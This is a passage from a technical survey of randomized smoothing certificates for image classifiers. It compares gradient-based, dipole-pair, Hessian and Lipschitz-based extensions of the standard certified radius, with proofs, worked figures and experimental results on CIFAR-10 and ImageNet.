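| ImageNet | 55% | 49% | 46% | 42% | 33% | 25% |

Uniform noise with standard deviation σ has λ = 1.73σ, so its radius at p = 0.8 is 1.04σ. Gaussian noise with a spread-out gradient gives about 1.24σ after sampling error, and it is also ahead at other values of p. The lead of uniform noise must therefore come from the networks rather than the formula, and the networks would have to keep a higher p or tolerate larger noise. The two sets of results come from different networks, so they don't show how the two kinds of noise would compare if the networks were trained in the same way.

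The ℓ1 certificates from uniform noise guarantee little against ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ2 shift spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ1 norm 55 times its ℓ2 norm, so an ℓ1 radius of 1.0 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.018. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore argue for their method when a system faces several kinds of attack at once, because one network with Gaussian noise keeps its full ℓ2 radius and gets larger ℓ1 and single-channel radii from the same votes.

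*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) replaced random sampling with a fixed set of noise values, so its certificates against ℓ1 attacks hold with certainty. On CIFAR-10 it outperformed uniform noise at intermediate noise levels and performed about the same at the lowest level (σ = 0.15). In 2026, Lin and colleagues reported far higher figures on CIFAR-10, with 84.3% at radius 0.5 and 76.1% at radius 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for their uniform baseline. But those figures depend on a linear approximation of the network, so they don't carry the same guarantee.

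### Why the ℓ2 gains were small

Gradient information improves ℓ2 certified accuracy at a given radius only through images that just miss the standard certificate. At radius 0.5 with σ = 0.5, the standard certificate needs p of at least 0.841. With a zero gradient, 0.707 is enough. With half the largest possible gradient, the requirement is about 0.80, so only images with p between 0.80 and 0.84 would gain. A network's gradients could therefore be well below the maximum on many images without changing the certified accuracy curve much.

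The ℓ1 certificate has no such restriction. At the same radius and noise level, it lowers the requirement to about 0.71 for every image whose gradient has no dominant component. This difference can explain why the same network shows a marginal ℓ2 gain and a large ℓ1 gain.

How far real gradients fall below the maximum is an open question. Mohapatra and colleagues measured the gradient norm of every image they certified but don't report its ratio to φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). The ℓ1 curves can't show the gap either, because the ℓ1 radius grows whether s is small or large.

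The bound of Cohen and colleagues is optimal only for certificates that use p alone, so it does not rule out a better ℓ2 radius from a certificate that uses more information. One conference reviewer of the paper by Mohapatra and colleagues wrote that they did not expect a better radius, because the bound is optimal.

### Certified accuracy since 2019

Networks have improved considerably since these experiments. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, while *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports 64.4% at that radius for denoised smoothing. In this method, a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise) cleans each noisy copy of the image before a large pretrained classifier labels it. On CIFAR-10, denoised smoothing certifies 57.0% at the same radius, close to the 58% that Salman and colleagues reported in 2019. Sun and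 colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image and the usual failure probability of 0.001.

These accuracies also show how p is distributed. An image with a standard radius of at least σ has p of at least 0.841, and a radius of at least 2σ means p is at least 0.977. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, 52.4% of images were classified correctly with p above 0.977, and only 10% were classified correctly with p between 0.5 and 0.841. Most correctly classified images are therefore in the range where even a zero gradient adds little.

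The same figures can be used to estimate the most that gradient information could add. If every image had a zero gradient and the certifier had its exact value, each radius would grow by the largest possible amount. The last column shows the resulting certified accuracy, interpolated between the radii that Sun and colleagues report.

| Dataset and σ | ℓ2 radius | p needed by standard certificate | Standard | Zero gradient everywhere |
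|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.9987 | 35.3% | about 40% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.977 | 28.6% | about 35% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.841 | 19.3% | about 31% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.977 | 52.4% | about 56% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.9987 | 34.8% | about 39% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.841 | 37.4% | about 47% |

Real gradients are not zero, so actual ℓ2 gains would be smaller. At p = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, halving the gradient from its maximum adds 0.085 to the radius, which would raise the ImageNet network's certified accuracy by less than two percentage points. For ℓ1 attacks, the last column is roughly what an exact certificate would guarantee if the gradients were spread over many coordinates, since the certified distance at right angles to the gradient is at least the zero-gradient radius.

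The gradient could help most in the rows with σ = 1.0, where p is lower, but in those rows a smaller σ gives a better result at the same radius without any gradient. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, the network with σ = 0.5 certifies 52.4% from p alone, more than the 47% that zero gradients would give with σ = 1.0. Large noise is needed only at large radii. With 10,000 copies, the σ = 0.5 network certifies nothing at radius 2.0, while the σ = 1.0 network certifies 24.0%.

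Sun and colleagues avoid part of this trade-off by choosing σ separately for each image. A second smoothed classifier predicts the best noise level, and its certified radius guarantees that this choice stays the same for nearby inputs. The final radius is the smaller of this radius and the main classifier's radius at the chosen σ. After fine-tuning, the method certified 60.6%, 48.0%, 33.6% and 17.0% of ImageNet images at radii 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The best earlier method with variable noise certified 55.8%, 41.0%, 30.8% and 25.2% at the same radii. Within the region where σ stays constant, the gradient certificate would apply unchanged.

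The improved networks also take longer to process each noisy copy. With a diffusion model in front of the classifier, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds for 10,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 image on an RTX 4090 graphics card. That is about nine times as long per copy as Cohen and colleagues needed on their 2018 card. At Sun and colleagues' speed, the 200,000 copies that Mohapatra and colleagues used would take almost five minutes per image.

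With only 10,000 noisy copies, the ℓ2 gradient bound is useless on ImageNet, but the ℓ1 bound still works. The lowest upper limit it can place on the slope along any single colour value is about 0.064 on CIFAR-10 and 0.072 on ImageNet. If no single colour value accounts for much of the gradient, either limit would give an ℓ1 radius of more than 1.1σ at p = 0.8, compared with 0.84σ from the standard certificate.

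## Dipole smoothing: replacing the gradient by opposite noise pairs

A small gradient enlarges the ℓ2 radius because it means that the base classifier's failures cannot all lie on one side of x. Estimating the gradient becomes harder as images get larger, so Levine and colleagues proposed an easier way to get similar information. Their method, Gaussian dipole smoothing, runs the base classifier on both x + ε and x − ε for each noise vector ε, then counts how often both points receive the winning class and how often only one does.

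Dipole smoothing uses the same smoothed classifier and changes only the certification procedure, which draws its noise in pairs, ε and −ε. Since −ε has the same distribution as ε, each member of a pair is an ordinary noisy copy of the input, and p does not change.

### Why opposite failures help the defender

An attack moves the noise distribution in one direction, which makes failures ahead of x in that direction more likely and failures behind x less likely. If x + ε and x − ε both fail, at most one of them lies ahead of x, whichever direction the attack takes, so they cannot both contribute to the same attack.

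The worst case for the standard certificate is a half-space, where every failure lies on the same side of x. When p is above 1/2, a half-space never fails on both members of an opposite noise pair, so each pair that fails together is evidence that the classifier is not a half-space.

The certificate uses two probabilities:

- C^S = E[ f(x+ε) f(x−ε) ], the probability that both copies receive the winning class;
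- C^N = E[ f(x+ε) − f(x+ε) f(x−ε) ], the probability that the first copy receives it and the second does not.

C^S and C^N sum to p. The probability that only the second copy succeeds is also C^N, so both copies fail with probability 1 − C^S − 2C^N, which can be anything from 0 to 1 − p.

### Theorem 3 and its proof

Let r be the length of the shift in units of σ, so that |δ| = σr. Theorem 3 of Levine and colleagues states that for every base classifier

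p(x+δ) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(C^N) − r ) + Φ( Φ⁻¹((1+C^S)/2) − r ) − Φ( Φ⁻¹((1−C^S)/2) − r ).

The right-hand side falls steadily as r grows, so a bisection finds the r at which it reaches 1/2. The certified radius is σr.

The proof splits f into two parts and finds the worst case of each.

1. The symmetric part f^S equals 1 at ε if f returns the winning class at both x + ε and x − ε. It therefore has the same value at ε and −ε. The non-symmetric part f^N equals 1 if f returns the winning class at x + ε only. The two parts add up to f.
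2. As in the slab proof, only the noise coordinate z along the shift matters, and the shift multiplies the weight of each z by exp(rz − r²/2).
3. For the non-symmetric part, the proof uses only its total, C^N. This is the problem that the standard certificate solves, so the worst case is a half-space, consisting of the points furthest behind x. It gives the first term of the theorem.
4. The symmetric part must take the same share at z as at −z. The combined weight of the two positions is proportional to exp(rz) + exp(−rz), which grows with the distance from x. The worst case therefore keeps the winning class as close to x as possible, in a centred slab of half-width σΦ⁻¹((1+C^S)/2). This gives the other two terms.
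5. Minimizing the two parts separately cannot give a higher value than minimizing them together, so the sum is a valid lower bound.

A single base classifier can also combine the two worst cases. Because C^N is at most (1 − C^S)/2, the half-space ends at or before the slab's rear plane, so the two regions do not overlap. This classifier fails everywhere beyond the slab's front plane and in a strip between the slab and the half-space behind it. It has the measured C^S and C^N, so nobody can prove a larger radius from these two numbers alone.

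Neither the dipole formula nor the gradient certificate contains the input dimension, but the dipole quantities are easier to estimate from samples. C^S and C^N are probabilities of yes-or-no events, so the error in estimating them by counting depends only on the number of pairs, whatever the input dimension. By contrast, the length of the gradient combines thousands of components, each with its own sampling error.

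### Worked numbers for p = 0.8

If f fails on 20% of the noisy copies, the radius depends on how many of these failures have a failure opposite them.

| Opposite copies | C^S | C^N | Both fail | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never fail together | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.842σ |
| fail independently | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.90σ |
| fail together for half of all failures | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.01σ |
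| always fail together | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.27σ |

If the classifier never fails on both members of an opposite noise pair, the slab reaches 0.842σ behind x, where the half-space of the non-symmetric part begins. With no strip between them, the two regions form one half-space, and the radius equals the standard radius.

When the two outcomes in a noise pair are independent, 18% of the noise fails beyond the front plane, 0.92σ ahead of x, and another 2% fails in the strip between 0.92σ and 0.99σ behind x. The front plane is slightly further from x than the half-space boundary, so the certified radius grows by 7%.

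If the opposite of every failing noise vector also fails, the non-symmetric part is empty and only the centred slab remains. This slab is also the worst classifier with zero gradient, so the dipole and gradient certificates agree. The sandwich arrangement therefore limits both in the same way, and no classifier can gain more than 0.46σ.

Independent outcomes give a useful reference case, and the next table extends it to other values of p.

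| p | Never fail together | Fail independently | Always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.253σ | 0.31σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.8 | 0.842σ | 0.90σ | 1.27σ |
| 0.9 | 1.282σ | 1.31σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.99 | 2.326σ | 2.328σ | 2.58σ |

If the two points in a noise pair fail independently, both fail with probability (1−p)², which is 16% at p = 0.6 and 0.01% at p = 0.99. Between these values of p, the gain falls from about a fifth of the standard radius to almost nothing. A classifier would gain much at high p only if its failures came in opposite pairs far more often than chance.

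### How the pairs differ from the gradient

Levine and colleagues say the two certificates give similar bounds. For the slab classifier with p = 0.8 and half the largest possible gradient, the gradient certificate gives a radius of 1.01σ and the dipole certificate gives 1.00σ. But the two methods measure different properties of the classifier, and either can give the larger radius.

Suppose p is again 0.8 and the failures lie in three evenly spaced 60° wedges around x. The wedges balance, so the gradient is zero and the gradient certificate gives 1.27σ. But f succeeds in the gap opposite each wedge, so no noise pair fails at both points, and the dipole certificate gives only the standard 0.84σ.

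Now suppose that half of the failures lie beyond a single plane 1.28σ ahead of x, and the other half lie off to the two sides, opposite each other. The failures at the sides cancel in the gradient, so its scaled norm of 0.175 comes only from those ahead. The certificate that uses this norm gives a radius of 0.96σ, and the dipole certificate gives 1.01σ.

Neither example shows which arrangement is common in real networks. For all of them, though, the dipole certificate has the advantage that a modest sample is enough to compute it.

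### What the pairs cost

For the same number of base classifier runs, the certifier has half as many independent samples, because the two members of a pair share one noise vector. It must also bound two probabilities from below, so each bound gets half of the failure probability α.

With 100,000 copies of an image, p = 0.8 and independent outcomes, both copies succeed in about 32,000 of the 50,000 pairs, and only the first succeeds in about 8,000. The lower bounds are about 0.633 for C^S and 0.155 for C^N, which give a radius of 0.88σ. The standard certificate gives 0.828σ from the same number of copies. Sampling error reduces the gain only slightly, and the calculation does not depend on image size.

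If the classifier is a half-space, dipole smoothing has no advantage, and its certified radius is 0.820σ, 1% smaller than the standard one.

The dipole certificate is also slightly smaller on images where f never fails. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, it reaches 0.947, while the standard certificate reaches its ceiling of 0.953. The whole loss comes from halving α. When all 50,000 pairs succeed, the lower bound on C^S is 0.99985. Apart from the change in α, this bound allows twice the failure probability that the standard bound on p does, because there are half as many samples. But the worst-case slab puts half of that probability behind x, which cancels the doubling.

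The loss from bounding two probabilities instead of one is largest near p = 1/2. If f succeeds on 51,000 of 100,000 copies, the standard lower bound on p is 0.505, which certifies a radius of only 0.013σ. If the two outcomes in each dipole pair are independent, the lower bounds on C^S and C^N are about 0.2537 and 0.2435. Their sum is 0.497, which is below 1/2, so the certifier abstains. With this number of copies and independent outcomes, dipole smoothing starts to give a larger radius than the standard certificate at p ≈ 0.55.

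A certifier could avoid part of this loss. C^N covers pairs in which the first copy succeeds and the second fails, but the order within a pair is arbitrary, so the certifier could count all pairs in which exactly one copy succeeds and halve the resulting bound. This more than halves the variance of the estimate without any further runs.

### The experiments

Levine and colleagues compared the dipole and standard certificates on individual images, using the same number of noisy copies, N, for both. They drew separate noise for each method, as in their tests of the gradient certificate, here because only the dipole certificate needs opposite pairs. They left out images that neither method certified correctly, so each chart covers fewer images than they tested.

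| Dataset | σ | Copies N | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 × 7 pixels | 0.12, 0.25, 0.50 | 10⁵ to 10⁸ | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12, 0.25, 0.50, 1.00 | 10⁵ | 500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12, 0.25, 0.50, 1.00 | 10⁶ | 100 |
| ImageNet | 0.25, 0.50, 1.00 | 10⁵ | 500 |
| ImageNet | 0.25, 0.50, 1.00 | 10⁶ | 100 |

On the small digits, dipole smoothing increased the certified radii of many images at sample sizes where the gradient certificate, computed with the same paper's pair estimator, showed no significant gains. The two-average estimator of Mohapatra and colleagues would have made the comparison closer.

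On CIFAR-10, dipole smoothing already helped at N = 10⁵ for every noise level of 0.25 or higher. Levine and colleagues call the improvements on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet modest and say they were clearest at N = 10⁶. At the speeds Cohen and colleagues reported, a million noisy copies take two and a half minutes per image on CIFAR-10 and 18 minutes on ImageNet. With only 100 images at N = 10⁶, one image shifts a share by a percentage point, so the charts show the direction of the effect better than its size.

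As with the gradient certificate on the small digits, the gains were mostly on images with small certified radii and grew with the noise level, while images with large radii sometimes had losses, typically less than 1%. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the losses were mainly on images for which every noisy copy succeeded.

The results are presented as charts of the change in radius per image and curves of certified accuracy, without tables. By a rough calculation, the effect on certified accuracy is likely to be small. To certify a radius of σ, the standard certificate needs p = 0.841, while dipole smoothing needs about 0.83 with independent pairs and no sampling error. Only images between these two values gain at that radius. In the ImageNet network of Sun and colleagues with σ = 0.5, 10% of all images were classified correctly with p between 0.5 and 0.841. If those images were spread evenly over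 that range, about 0.4% of all images would have p between 0.83 and 0.841.

### Two cases where dipole smoothing did worse

Dipole smoothing appeared to do worse than the standard certificate in only one ImageNet setting, σ = 0.50 and N = 10⁵, where many images appeared to lose more than 1% of their radius. Levine and colleagues traced this to their code, adapted from that of Cohen and colleagues, which rounds each radius to three significant figures.

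If every copy of an image succeeds, both radii are fixed multiples of σ, so their ratio should be the same at every noise level. The recorded radii are 0.947 and 0.953 at σ = 0.25, a ratio of 99.37%, and 1.89 and 1.91 at σ = 0.50, a ratio of 98.95%. Without rounding, the ratio is about 99.4% at both noise levels, a loss of about 0.6%. Many ImageNet images had no failures, so rounding raised the recorded loss above 1% for a large group of images at σ = 0.50.

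The other case is on 7 × 7 MNIST digits with σ = 0.50 and N = 10⁵, where dipole smoothing did underperform. Levine and colleagues think the likely cause is estimation error, which matters most near p = 1/2. Strong noise on such small images pushes more of them into that range, where, as in the example with 51,000 successes, the standard certificate can still give a small radius when the pairs give none. Using more copies reduces this loss because both bounds tighten as N grows.

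### Later work

Later work on certification does not appear to have adopted opposite noise pairs. In late 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues still start from p alone, with the half-space as the worst case. Papers that use additional information mostly get it from other measurements, and they cite Levine and colleagues for the gradient. Ettedgui and colleagues, for example, cite them before proposing to probe the classifier with several noise distributions.

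*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* also lists the gradient as the only extra measurement that earlier certificates had obtained from hard labels alone. Its general framework covers only averages of f weighted by known functions, such as the gradient and the success rate under a second noise distribution. C^S falls outside this framework because it multiplies the outputs of f at two different points. The usual generalization of the Neyman–Pearson lemma therefore does not apply to it directly, so the proof of Theorem 3 has to split f first.

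The second noise distribution has produced clearer gains than the opposite noise pairs. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, σ = 1.00 and networks trained on noisy images, it raised the average certified radius by 4.9% on CIFAR-10 and by 10.8% on ImageNet. These results used generalized Gaussian noise, so they do not apply directly to dipole smoothing, which uses ordinary Gaussian noise.

Both methods waste the copies used for a second measurement when an image has no failures. For ImageNet, if every copy in the first round succeeds, *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* keeps the original noise in the second round and uses the standard certificate. A dipole certifier could use the 100 copies that select the label to make a similar choice.

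*Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) uses an idea similar to dipole smoothing for base classifiers with a known symmetry, such as those whose label stays the same when the input is rotated. The certificate takes the worst case over only the classifiers with that symmetry and at least the measured p. In dipole smoothing, the symmetry is a reflection through x, which a real network satisfies only in part. C^S and C^N measure how far it holds at each input, so computing the certificate doesn't require knowing the network's design.

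## What the Hessian, further derivatives or a Lipschitz bound could add

The gradient gives only the slope of p at x, so certificates built on it must allow for the worst case along the rest of the path. Further derivatives at x, starting with the Hessian, or a limit on the slope along the whole path could provide more information. In theory, all the derivatives at x determine the exact safe region, but estimating even the Hessian takes a lot of computation. Using a limit on the slope takes almost no computation per image, but only specially built networks have a useful one.

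### All derivatives at one point determine the whole function

Mohapatra and colleagues state in Theorem 2 that, for any base classifier, the Gaussian-smoothed p(x) equals its Taylor series everywhere. All its derivatives at a single point therefore determine its value at any distance, whereas the Taylor series of many smooth functions is accurate only near the point where the derivatives are taken.

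The proof starts from p(x+δ), the average of f over the shifted noise. The density of that noise equals its Taylor series in δ for shifts of any length. Substituting this series into the average and exchanging the sum with the average gives the Taylor series of p. The exchange is valid because the k-th derivative of a Gaussian density grows only about as fast as √(k!), while the series divides it by k!, so the terms shrink to zero for any δ.

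Two smoothed classifiers with all the same derivatives at x are therefore the same function. Knowing all the derivatives would determine p at every input, and so the exact region where p exceeds 1/2. Inputs whose winning class has less than half of the votes would still get no certificate.

The one-dimensional classifier of Cohen and colleagues with p = 0.6 and an infinite true radius shows how the second derivative helps. Its gradient at x is the same as a centred slab's, but its second derivative is +0.36/σ², because p rises on both sides of x, while the slab's is −0.47/σ².

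### The limits on large-norm radii

Mohapatra and colleagues used the theorem to argue that three negative results from 2020 "can not hold" for certificates that use higher derivatives. Those results concern ℓq norms, which are calculated by raising each colour value's absolute change to the power q, adding these powers and taking the q-th root. A larger q puts more weight on the largest change, and ℓ∞ is the limit as q grows. For q above 2, all three results imply that the certified radius shrinks with the number of dimensions d in proportion to d^(1/q − 1/2), which is 1/√d for ℓ∞.

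*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest argument. It considers noise that is independent and identically distributed across the d colour values, with standard deviation σ, and a half-space classifier that depends only on the sum of the values. The noise in that sum has standard deviation σ√d. An attacker who adds c to every value moves the sum by cd, so a c of order σ/√d is enough to change the label.

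For two classes, Kumar and colleagues' upper bound on the ℓ∞ radius is σ/√(2(1−p)d), whatever the shape of the noise. At p = 0.8 this is 1.58σ/√d, and Gaussian noise already certifies 0.84σ/√d, so changing the noise could not double the radius at that p. For noise drawn uniformly from a cube, they proved a smaller upper bound of 3.46σ/d.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick et al., 2020) considers any noise distribution, including those whose values depend on each other. It proves that if the noise guarantees a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier, its variance must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the colour values. If an attacker may change every value in an ImageNet image by up to 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the winning class leads by at least 50 percentage points, the bound requires noise with a standard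 deviation of at least 0.61, while Gaussian noise needs 18. Both figures grow as √d, so the noise will hide the content of large enough images.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* extends the limit to noise that changes with the input. The only accuracy assumption in its theorem is that, for any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier gives clearly different smoothed probabilities. Gaussian noise reaches the best possible growth rate for every q, and ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii cannot grow with the dimension either.

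All three theorems apply only to certificates that use label probabilities alone and must hold for every base classifier with those probabilities. A certificate that uses more information has to hold for fewer classifiers, so the theorems do not cover it. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* describes this as a way around the limit it proves. It cites a "full-information" method by Dvijotham and colleagues, which computes many averages of the base classifier's outputs and was about 100 times slower than using p alone.

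### What the theorem leaves unsolved

Mohapatra and colleagues are right that the barrier does not apply in principle, but they go too far in saying that the exact safe region implies large radii for every norm. The exact region is only as large as the smoothed classifier's robustness allows. If the classifier is a half-space that weights every colour value equally, its true ℓ∞ radius is σΦ⁻¹(p)/√d, and measuring more derivatives cannot enlarge it.

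The theorem also gives no method for a finite number of samples. Along a fixed direction, the k-th term of the series at distance rσ is at most r^k/(2√(k!)) in absolute value. Summing the omitted terms shows that derivatives up to order 7 are enough to approximate p to within 0.01 at distance σ. At 2σ, this bound requires order 16.

| Order of derivative | Distinct entries on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
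| 1 (gradient) | 3,072 |
| 2 (Hessian) | 4.7 million |
| 3 | 4.8 billion |
| 7 | about 5 × 10²⁰ |

The number of directions causes the difficulty. The certifier can easily estimate p at one chosen point x + δ by running the vote there, but a certificate has to cover all shifts of a given length at once. The table shows how much is needed to describe p in every direction.

Other results also prove that an exact certificate exists without giving a practical way to compute it. The one by Ettedgui and colleagues needs an exponential number of noise distributions. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* proves that for two classes a single extra probability can be enough, but the second noise distribution must then cover exactly the region where f returns one of the classes, and choosing it requires knowing that region in advance.

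### Adding the second derivative along the shift

The Hessian is the natural next quantity to measure. Let κ be σ² times the second derivative of p along the shift, so that κ has no units. With z and g(z) as in the slab proof, κ = E[(z² − 1)g(z)].

The generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma accepts this average as another constraint. The straight line in the slab proof becomes a quadratic, and the worst classifier returns the winning class where

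exp(rz) ≤ λ₀ + λ₁z + λ₂z².

An exponential curve crosses a quadratic at most three times, so the winning region can consist of a slab around x and a half-space behind it, with a strip of failures between them, as in the worst case for dipole smoothing. Constraining the full Hessian would make the quadratic depend on every noise coordinate. Using only the second derivative along the shift still gives a valid radius, though perhaps a smaller one.

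The centred slab with p = 0.8 and zero gradient has κ = −0.45, the lowest value possible at that p, so any higher measured value rules it out. The table shows the worst classifier for each κ at the same p and gradient, found by solving the constraints numerically.

| κ | Failures ahead of x | Other failures | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.450 | 10%, beyond 1.28σ | 10%, more than 1.28σ behind x | 1.27σ |
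| −0.225 | 7.2%, beyond 1.46σ | 12.8%, from 0.81σ to 1.40σ behind x | 1.43σ |
| 0 | 3.2%, beyond 1.85σ | 16.8%, from 0.20σ to 0.67σ behind x | 1.81σ |
| 0.196 | none | 20%, within 0.25σ on either side of x | unlimited |

A higher κ forces the failures closer to x, where they already count toward 1 − p but help the attacker little. If κ were 0 in every direction, the radius would be more than twice the standard 0.84σ.

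For an ℓ2 radius, κ has to be high in every direction, because the attacker will choose the direction where it is lowest. Over any set of perpendicular directions, the squares of κ add up to at most 2p(1−p). At p = 0.8 this limit is 0.32, so at most six of 3,072 perpendicular directions on CIFAR-10 can have κ at or below −0.225. A random direction will almost always have κ close to zero, which poses no danger, but the certifier still has to find the few that don't, or prove that there are none.

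### The cost of measuring a Hessian

The formula for the Hessian uses the same noisy votes as the gradient, with products of pairs of noise values in place of single values. No published certificate appears to have used a measured Hessian. Mohapatra and colleagues estimated only first derivatives and described their method as a "proof-of-concept" for using local information.

Sampling error explains much of the difficulty. Suppose the true Hessian is zero and failures at p = 0.8 occur independently of the noise. Random-matrix theory predicts that the lowest κ in a Hessian estimated from N copies will still be about

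−( 2√((1−p)d/N) + d/N ).

With 100,000 copies this is −0.19 on CIFAR-10, which would still exclude the slab. On ImageNet it is −2.6, which is uninformative because no classifier can go below −0.484. Reducing the error to about 0.05 takes a million copies on CIFAR-10 and about 49 million on ImageNet. At the speeds Cohen and colleagues reported, that would take two and a half minutes per image on CIFAR-10 and 15 hours per image on ImageNet. Storing the ImageNet matrix takes 45 gigabytes in single precision.

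These figures describe typical sampling error, but a certificate needs a bound that holds for every base classifier. For the gradient's pair estimator, the proved bound required 18 times as many copies as an estimate from the typical error. If the ratio were similar for the Hessian, even CIFAR-10 would take about 45 minutes per image.

The trace of the Hessian takes little compute to estimate. It is the sum of the second derivatives along all d perpendicular axes, and it equals E[f(x+ε)(|ε|²/σ² − d)]/σ². This formula uses only the length of each noise vector and the classifier's output on that noisy copy, so the certifier can estimate the trace without storing a matrix. At p = 0.8 on CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies give σ² times the trace with a typical error of about 0.1. That product is −0.45 for the slab, but it can be as low as −22 for a classifier that fails only on the longest 20% of noise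 vectors.

Only that classifier reaches −22, so measuring this value exactly would give its true radius, about 8σ, whereas the gradient certificate gives 1.27σ. A real network will lie in between, and nobody appears to have derived a certificate from the trace. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* also uses the lengths of the noise vectors, through its second noise distribution, and reaches ℓ2 radii of order √d under assumptions.

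### A limit on the base network's slope

All of these measurements describe p at x. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the base network can change, and if it holds everywhere, it applies along the whole path.

Hard labels have no Lipschitz bound, because they jump from one class to another. Suppose instead that f returns a score between 0 and 1 for the winning class, and this score changes by at most L per unit of distance. Let p be the average score under the noise. Shifting the input shifts every noisy copy by the same amount, so p also changes by at most L per unit. Its slope is at most the smaller of L and the usual smoothing bound, φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ.

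Take p = 0.8, σ = 1 and L = 0.3.

1. At p = 0.8, the smoothing limit is 0.280, which is below L. It rises as p falls and reaches 0.3 at p = 0.775, after a distance of 0.087.
2. From there, L is the tighter limit. Falling from 0.775 to 0.5 at a rate of 0.3 takes another 0.916.
3. The total radius is 1.00, compared with 0.842 from the standard certificate.

Taking the smaller of the two limits still wastes information, because no single classifier attains both. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* finds the steepest smoothed score when both constraints apply together. Without the Lipschitz bound, the steepest classifier is a half-space, which jumps from 0 to 1 at a flat boundary. With the bound it cannot jump, so the worst case is a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 at the maximum rate L, over a distance of 1/L. The slope of p is then at most

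L( Φ((t + 1/L)/σ) − Φ(t/σ) ),

where t is the position at which the ramp starts, chosen so that its average score is p.

Following this limit from p = 0.8 down to 1/2 gives a radius of 1.21 in the example. The paper's slightly more conservative formula divides Φ⁻¹(p) by the largest slope of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) near x. With the slope limit at x itself, it gives 1.17.

The gain depends on σL, which has no units. The table follows the ramp's slope limit for several values.

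| σL | Radius at p = 0.8 | Radius at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| no limit | 0.84σ | 2.33σ |
| 0.72 | 0.91σ | 2.50σ |
| 0.48 | 0.99σ | 2.69σ |
| 0.30 | 1.21σ | 3.11σ |

Unlike the gradient, a Lipschitz bound still helps when p is high. At p = 0.99, even a zero gradient gives a certified radius of only 2.58σ, which is smaller than the radius from a Lipschitz bound with σL = 0.48. L depends only on the network, so the certifier computes it once and needs no extra noisy copies of the input.

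### How small L is for real networks

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* compares two ways to find the Lipschitz constant L for CIFAR-10 networks. One multiplies the Lipschitz bounds of the separate layers, which gives a bound that holds everywhere. The other searches for the steepest change within 0.15 of an input, which gives an estimate with no guarantee. The paper tests a standard ResNet-110 and LiResNet, an architecture designed to keep L small.

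| Network | Noise in training | Local estimate | Product of layer limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | none | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet | 0.50 | 4.8 | 6 |
| ResNet-110 | none | 235 | 23 billion |
| ResNet-110 | 0.50 | 19 | 9.7 billion |
| ResNet-110 | 1.00 | 3.8 | 132 billion |

Training with noise makes both networks much smoother by the local estimate. But the guaranteed Lipschitz bound for ResNet-110 stays in the billions, so it adds nothing to the standard certificate. LiResNet with a bound of L = 6 and smoothing noise of σ = 0.12 has σL = 0.72. At p = 0.8, this raises the certified radius from 0.101 to 0.109, an 8% gain that the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds can guarantee.

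The paper's illustration uses L = 4, based on values from the same LiResNet, which would give a radius of 0.119. But such a value comes from local estimates, and the theorem needs a limit that holds wherever the noise lands. The search stayed within 0.15 of the clean image, while a typical noise vector on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.12 has length 6.7, and the network could be steeper at that distance.

In an experiment on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the paper smoothed LiResNet with σ = 0.12 and 10,000 noisy copies per image. It compared the standard certified accuracy, the accuracy from the Lipschitz radius with estimated values of L, and the accuracy under attack. The Lipschitz curve was closer to the attack results than the standard curve. The paper therefore attributes part of the gap between certified and observed robustness to the network's smoothness, which the standard certificate does not use. It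 presents the Lipschitz curve as an approximation, not a guarantee.

The attack results also probably overstate the network's robustness. The paper notes that it did not attack the smoothed classifier directly and that a stronger attack would lower the observed accuracy. Some of the gap could therefore come from a weak attack, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of smoothness.

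Using scores also changes how the certifier estimates p. It can no longer count successes, so it uses a confidence bound for the mean of numbers between 0 and 1. The paper uses an empirical Bernstein bound, which is tighter when the scores vary little. The guarantee covers the classifier that averages scores, whose label can differ from the majority vote.

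## Gradient information when the output is a number

A regression model returns a number, such as a steering angle or a person's age. Almost any change to the input changes that number slightly, so a certificate has to specify how much change is acceptable. In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank smooth a regression model f by averaging its outputs over Gaussian noise v, which gives g(x) = E[f(x+v)]. They certify a distance R such that moving the input by up to R changes g(x) by at most a tolerance ε.

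### From a vote to a variance

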